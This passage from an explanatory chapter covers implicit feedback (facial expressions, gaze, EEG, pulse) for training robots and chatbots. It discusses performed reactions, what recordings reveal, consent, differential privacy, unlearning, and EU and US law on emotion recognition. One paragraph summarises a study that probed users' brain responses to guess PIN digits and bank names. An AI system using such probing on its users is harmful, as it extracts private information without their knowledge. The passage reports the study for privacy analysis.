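In both systems, producing the response was a success because the researchers had chosen it as the goal. If a company treated a strong visual response as a sign of enjoyment, the same search could produce striking images that nobody liked. To test this, researchers could train one image generator on decoded approval and another on ratings, then have people judge both sets of images a week later. If decoded approval kept rising while the later judgements got worse, that would be the first direct evidence of this problem in a system trained on brain signals.

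### Performing for the camera

People can also adjust their reactions to control the system. An owner who knows that grimaces make the robot quieter can grimace at every clatter, including ones they hardly noticed. Users of Xiaohongshu and Douyin already do the same with clicks.

A deliberate grimace may carry more information than a spontaneous one. In the earlier example, the owner grimaced at only 40% of the movements they disliked, so a calm face left a 20% chance of dislike. If the owner deliberately grimaces at 90% of them, that chance falls to 4%. But the owner then has to watch the robot and decide when to make a face, which makes the feedback explicit. It takes about as much effort as pressing a button and is harder to read.

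Performed reactions do more damage when people want different things. Suppose a robot averages the reactions of two owners. One mildly dislikes fast clearing (−1) and the other strongly likes it (+3), so the average is +1 and the robot works fast. If the first owner acts horrified (−5), the average falls to −1 and the robot slows down. The second owner can respond with exaggerated delight (+5), which brings the average to zero. The robot can no longer tell who cared more, which involuntary reactions might have shown.

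People can withhold reactions too. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model users who become less likely to click after their opinions have shifted a lot. Clicking less can limit the shift, and it benefits people who care strongly about keeping their opinions. For people who care more about the content, *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* finds that gradually clicking less is at best as good as always clicking. An owner who keeps a straight face to avoid influencing the robot has a similar disadvantage, because the robot also stops learning what they like.

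An extraction model trained on spontaneous faces may read performed ones with high confidence, since they are often clearer. Retraining it to discount exaggerated expressions would penalise people who are naturally expressive, and people determined to perform could learn subtler expressions. Cui and colleagues kept reactions spontaneous by explaining their purpose only after the sessions. The maker of a household robot has no final session to wait for, and once owners know that the robot learns from their faces, they can't go back to reacting as if it didn't.

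## Privacy, consent and the law

A robot's owner can avoid giving feedback through its buttons by not pressing them, but would find it hard to suppress facial expressions all evening. The camera also keeps recording when nobody has an opinion to express. At 30 frames a second, a three-hour dinner produces 324,000 images, which show the guests as well as the owner. These images reveal more than the single judgement of the robot in a thumbs-down, including who came to dinner, who drank a lot and whose hands shook.

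### What the recordings reveal

Eye movements can identify a person because people differ in how long their eyes rest on things and how their eyes move between them. Software can use these differences to match a new recording with an old one. In *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Streaming Eye-Tracking Data*, David-John, Hosfelt and colleagues (2021) identified people in virtual reality up to 85% of the time under natural viewing conditions. A chatbot company could use the same method to link an anonymous account to one under the user's real name.

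Gaze can also reveal information about health. Jones, Klaiman and colleagues (2023) tested an eye tracker on children aged 16 to 30 months at specialist autism clinics. It detected 71.0% of the children whom experts diagnosed as autistic, and gave a negative result for 80.7% of the others. If a company ran a test this accurate on 1,000 children, 30 of them autistic, the test would flag about 21 of the autistic children and 187 of the others. A false inference about someone's health can do as much harm as a true one, and the person may never learn that anyone made it.

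A system that reads brain signals can probe for private information without the user noticing. In *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Martinovic, Davies and colleagues (2012) showed pictures and numbers to 28 people wearing an inexpensive gaming headset. The brain responds more strongly to something significant or familiar, so the researchers could use the responses to guess details such as a person's bank or a digit of their PIN. The signals reduced uncertainty by about 15–40% compared with random guessing, which for a single digit is like narrowing ten equally likely options to between four and seven. An image generator that reads EEG also chooses what the user sees, so its operator could insert a bank's logo and record the response.

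Pulse recordings can reveal heart disease. In the Apple Heart Study (2019), about 419,000 people wore a smartwatch that checked for irregular pulses. When the watch detected an irregular pulse in someone also wearing a medical heart monitor, the monitor confirmed atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, 84% of the time. An ordinary camera can also measure pulse from tiny changes in skin colour, so a company that records faces to detect smiles may also be storing information about its users' pulses.

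Faces may even carry hints of political views. Kosinski (2021) trained a model on over a million profile photographs. Given a liberal and a conservative, it could tell which was which 72% of the time, compared with 55% for people. Part of the signal came from how people presented themselves, such as the angle of the head, so the result might not carry over to people filmed during everyday activities.

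Most of these studies used better equipment or more carefully chosen material than a chatbot with a webcam would have. Webcam gaze estimates that are off by several lines of text probably can't support a diagnosis. But a company that keeps the video can analyse it again when better software appears, so users can't know at the time of recording what it will later reveal.

### Recording, inference and training

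Suppose a chatbot company asks to use a user's webcam to learn which answers they like. The user has to decide whether the camera may record them, what the company may infer from the recording, and whether it may train a model on the result.

A user who accepts the browser's camera prompt agrees only to being recorded. They may think the camera is for a video call, and a flatmate reading over their shoulder hasn't agreed to anything. Permission to infer which of two answers the user prefers doesn't cover other inferences from the same gaze trace, which might suggest dyslexia if the user reads many lines twice. The company therefore has to name the inferences it will make and ask again before adding new ones.

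Training a model on these signals needs separate permission because it affects other people and is hard to undo. A user might be glad for a chatbot to shorten its answers based on their eye movements but not want that data used to train a model that millions of people use.

Cui and colleagues obtained consent to film the people who watched Robotaxi, but waited until after the sessions to explain how they would use the reactions. That was a reasonable compromise for an experiment, because they gave the explanation before training their network. With the same delay, a chatbot that learns continuously would have used many reactions before its users received an explanation. Chang and colleagues told their online workers about the gaze recording in advance and obtained consent. They kept no video and replaced the workers' account numbers before releasing the data. They warn that work like theirs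 might encourage companies to track people's eyes without consent.

Consent also requires a real chance to refuse. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. If a chatbot stops working when the user covers the camera, the user's consent is hard to call freely given.

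If a company collects data only from users who consent, its system will learn more from some groups than from others. With equal numbers of younger and older users, if 80% of the younger users and 30% of the older ones allowed the camera, older users would supply only 27% of the gaze data. The company could use ratings to fill the gap, as it could for people whose faces are hard to read.

### Protections and their cost

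The simplest protection is to process the recording on the user's device. The webcam tracker WebGazer runs inside the browser, so video doesn't have to leave the computer. Accuracy need not suffer if the device can run the same model. However, the developer can't watch the video to see why the model misread someone, so a systematic error, such as misreading a squint in sunlight, may go unnoticed for longer.

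The device can also send a few features instead of the whole gaze trace. At ten points a second, a minute of reading produces 600 positions, whereas dwell time and revisits for two answers are four numbers. This may reduce accuracy only slightly, since a single feature, gaze switches, was the best indicator of people's certainty about pairs of images. For long chatbot answers, the company could leave the camera off and rely on mouse movements.

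Features can still identify people. A company that has discarded the video also can't extract better features later. David-John and colleagues tested a system that gives an app only a reduced version of the gaze data, for example with added noise or fewer samples. It cut the identification rate from as much as 85% to as little as 30%, and added less than 1.5 degrees of error when predicting where people would look. At 60 cm, 1.5 degrees is about 1.6 cm, which matters for text but hardly matters for pictures shown side by side.

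Differential privacy adds noise with a mathematical guarantee. Let M be the procedure that produces the released result, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S)

Differential privacy adds noise so that, with a small ε, the result looks nearly the same whether or not any one person took part. Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues (2019) applied it to gaze recordings of 20 people reading comics, newspapers and textbooks in virtual reality. The noise prevented the researchers' software from recognising the readers or their gender, but the software could still tell fairly well which kind of document they were reading.

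For preference labels, the user's device could add the noise by sometimes reversing a label before sending it. To satisfy the guarantee for one label, it sends the true prediction with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1, each label has a 73% chance of being sent unreversed. If the gaze model is right 64% of the time, about 56% of the labels that reach the company are right (0.73 × 0.64 + 0.27 × 0.36), and the company needs roughly five times as many labels to learn as much. Because the reversals are random and their rate is known, the corrected DPO loss can remove their average effect.

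The guarantee weakens as a person contributes more labels. Ten such labels can add up to ε = 10, which raises the bound to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, too high to give much protection. Differential privacy therefore works best for learning what a large group prefers from a few reactions per person. It is poorly suited to a household robot, which needs many accurate readings of the same owner.

### Why deletion comes too late

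Deleting a recording doesn't remove its effect on a model that has already learned from it. At each training step, the model's weights w change according to the error on some examples:

new w = old w − learning rate × gradient of the loss on those examples

Suppose a very simple model stores the average reaction to clatter in ten homes. Nine homes average −0.2 and the tenth averages −1, so the model stores −0.28. If the tenth family deletes its videos, the model still stores −0.28. The developer can correct this average by subtracting the family's contribution, but can't simply do the same in a neural network, because each example changes the weights, and every later training step starts from those changed weights.

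The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the deleted data. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduce the computation this takes by dividing the data into portions, training a separate model on each, and combining their predictions. With 20 portions, deleting one person's data means retraining one of the 20 models. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which can lower accuracy, particularly when the dataset is small.

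With implicit feedback, the effect of a recording also spreads from one model to another. A gaze recording helps to train an extraction model, which labels preference pairs, which train a chatbot. Removing the recording's effect completely would require retraining both models. A regulator can demand that a company delete models as well as data, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 when it ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete users' photos and the face recognition models it had developed with them. A company could avoid some of the problem by waiting a month before training on recordings, so that people have time to change their minds.

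Simulated signals avoid filming new users but still depend on recordings of real people. A model that predicts gaze from text is trained on the eye movements of readers, who also have an interest in what happens to their data. A model that generates realistic recordings may reproduce parts of the ones it learned from. Predicted gaze does protect the current user, since it contains no information about them. But if a company simulates a particular owner from past reactions, the simulation is a record of that owner's personality, and deleting the original videos won't remove it.

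### European law

The EU's AI Act regulates what a system infers as well as what it records. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists satisfaction and amusement among the emotions and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes merely detecting an obvious expression, unless the system uses that expression to infer an emotion.

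According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a broadcaster that counts its presenters' smiles isn't recognising emotions, but a system that infers happiness is. A robot that logs a grimace would therefore meet the definition only if it treats the grimace as displeasure, which it must do to use the grimace as feedback. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* warns that developers may still exploit the distinction by describing their products as smile detectors.

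Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The Commission's guidelines, which don't bind courts, give examples on both sides of the line:

| Outside the ban | Inside the ban |
|---|---|
| Tracking where students look during an online exam to detect cheating | Inferring students' interest or attention |
| A language app that a person chooses to use at home | The same app when a school requires it |
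| Detecting anger in a call centre's customers | Detecting anger in its staff |
| Inferring mood from the words of a text | Inferring mood from the way someone types |

The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission interprets narrowly. An employer may measure stress or lack of concentration when either creates a specific danger, for example when someone is operating dangerous machinery, but may not use the data to judge performance. The exceptions don't cover protecting property or monitoring general wellbeing or job satisfaction. The guidelines also place care robots outside the ban, even if they sometimes pick up the emotions of staff, because their main purpose is not to assess employees. An institution that uses these robots must still make sure that the readings don't harm its staff.

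Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk. Its makers will have to manage risks, check their training data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and meet accuracy requirements. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early. The regulation also allows developers to process sensitive data in more circumstances to detect bias, with strict safeguards. Without such data, they can't easily tell whether a model reads some groups' faces less accurately than others'.

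The duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating was not postponed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, confirms that the Act's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The duty applies to professional users, so a café with a coffee robot that reads faces has to inform its customers, but someone who uses the same robot privately doesn't have to inform guests.

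The GDPR also applies, and it defines biometric data more narrowly. A recording of someone's face or eyes counts only if technical processing makes it possible to identify them uniquely. Using such data for identification, or processing health data, generally requires explicit consent or another special justification. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2022 that data from which sensitive facts can be deduced gets the same protection, so a gaze trace could become health data if a company uses it to look for dyslexia. If the company predicts only which answer someone prefers, the trace is probably ordinary personal data, but the company still needs a legal basis and may not collect more than its purpose requires. The household exemption covers the robot's owner, but not a manufacturer that collects the recordings for itself.

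The definition of biometric data that applies to the ban on emotion recognition is unsettled. The Commission's guidelines use a broad one that includes eye tracking, heartbeats and EEG, whether or not they identify anyone. However, a passage of the Act reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 14* page says the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the GDPR's narrower definition would leave many emotion readers outside the ban. The broad reading fits the ban's purpose better, since an employer who can see that a worker is unhappy usually already knows who the worker is.

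### American states and UNESCO

The United States has no federal equivalent, and state laws mostly protect particular kinds of data. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. A company must explain in writing what it is collecting and why, and obtain a written release. It must destroy the data when the purpose for collecting it has been met or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. A 2024 amendment limited each person to one payment, however many times the company scanned them.

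Software that marks points on a face to measure a frown may well be scanning face geometry. But in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a face signature that can't identify the person falls outside the Illinois law. Gaze coordinates, pulse and EEG aren't on the law's list of biometric identifiers. A webcam system could therefore need a release for its face model but not for its gaze model, even though both predict the same preference.

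Four other states have passed laws on neural data, and these laws differ in which parts of the nervous system they cover. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves in the rest of the body.

| State | Nervous system covered | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024) | Central and peripheral | The data must be used, or intended for use, to identify people |
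| California (2024) | Central and peripheral | Excludes information inferred from non-neural data |
| Montana (2025) | Central and peripheral | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation and breathing rate |
| Connecticut (2025, in force since July 2026) | Central only | Excludes measurements of peripheral nerves |

An EEG decoder that detects errors would fall under the definitions in California, Montana and Connecticut. In Colorado, its maker could argue that it isn't covered because it doesn't identify anyone. Connecticut's definition excludes skin conductance because it depends on peripheral nerves. In California and Montana, coverage depends on whether a court sees sweating as nerve activity or as a physical effect of it. None of the four definitions clearly includes gaze or facial expressions. A company could therefore avoid these rules by inferring the same displeasure from a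 frown instead of an EEG signal, although other privacy laws might still apply.

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It takes a broader approach, treating neural data as sensitive and also addressing other data, such as eye movements, when someone uses them to infer mental states. It calls for explicit consent and warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity or profile staff. The recommendation isn't binding, but legislators could use its definition, which doesn't depend on the type of sensor.

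### Paid to have preferences

Suppose a company in the EU pays people to compare chatbot answers at home. To get more information from each comparison, it films their faces and eyes and predicts which answer they prefer and how strongly. It never uses this data to assess the workers. Whether this breaks the AI Act's ban depends mainly on whether inferring a preference counts as inferring an emotion.

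The annotators' homes almost certainly count as workplaces, because the Commission's guidelines cover virtual workplaces and self-employed contractors. The medical and safety exceptions don't apply. The recordings are biometric data under the Commission's broad definition.

The company's best argument is that a preference is a judgement about two answers, which people can make without any feeling. An annotator may choose the more accurate explanation of a tax rule while bored by both. The GDPR's definition of profiling lists personal preferences but doesn't mention emotions, which suggests that EU law can treat them separately. The company could also cite the exam example, since following someone's gaze isn't emotion recognition in itself. Annotators are already paid to reveal their preferences, so the company learns nothing from the prediction that it hasn't openly asked for.

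On the other side, the preamble names satisfaction as an emotion, and the Commission says companies can't escape the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. A face model that picks answer A because the annotator smiled at that answer has used a sign of satisfaction, even if its only output is the letter A. The strength of a preference is even closer to a feeling. The guidelines also ban systems that infer students' interest, which is arguably no more emotional than a preference. By agreeing to press a button, an annotator doesn't also agree to reveal annoyance, tiredness or dislike of the employer.

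A system that predicts someone's choice from their gaze might also count as inferring an intention, because gaze drifts towards the chosen option just before the key press. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the ban may therefore exclude intentions, though it notes that the Dutch data protection authority includes them. The Commission, in its guidelines, and Wolters Kluwer also favour including them. If the ban does exclude intentions, the gaze system would be legal at work but still high-risk, and the company would have to tell annotators about it.

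The result probably depends on the design:

| Signal and output | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Face; "pleased" or "displeased" | Banned |
| Face; "prefers A" or "prefers B" | Probably banned, because the model relies on signs of satisfaction |
| Gaze; "prefers A" or "prefers B" | Open |
| Gaze; attentive or bored | Probably banned |

Replacing the camera with mouse tracking might not resolve the legal question, because the guidelines count typing patterns and body movements as biometric data. A university could rely on the Act's exemption for systems built solely for scientific research. A company that trains a commercial chatbot on the readings would find it harder to use that exemption, although it could argue that it is still developing a product.

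If the annotators find their work through an online platform, a second ban may apply. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) forbids such platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. Its data rules cover people without an employment contract, and platforms based outside the EU if the work takes place inside it. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The ban covers any personal data, which avoids the dispute over biometric data, but "psychological state" raises the same question about preferences. The ban also applies only to platforms, so if the AI company records the annotators on its own website, as Chang and colleagues did with workers from Mechanical Turk, the company could argue that the platform isn't monitoring anyone.

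Asking the annotators for consent wouldn't solve the problem. The AI Act's ban has no exception for consent, and the European Union states in the directive's preamble that platforms shouldn't rely on workers' consent, because workers often can't refuse without harming their position. Illinois, by contrast, lets an employer make a biometric release a condition of the job.

The case that the ban applies is stronger for face models, because satisfaction is on the Act's list of emotions and is what the company wants to infer from a smile. The ban may or may not cover the gaze system. The company would risk a large fine for a small gain. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The annotators already state their preferences by pressing a key, so the camera mostly adds information about how sure they are. Response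 time indicates this almost as well as gaze does, and the company could also ask the annotators directly.
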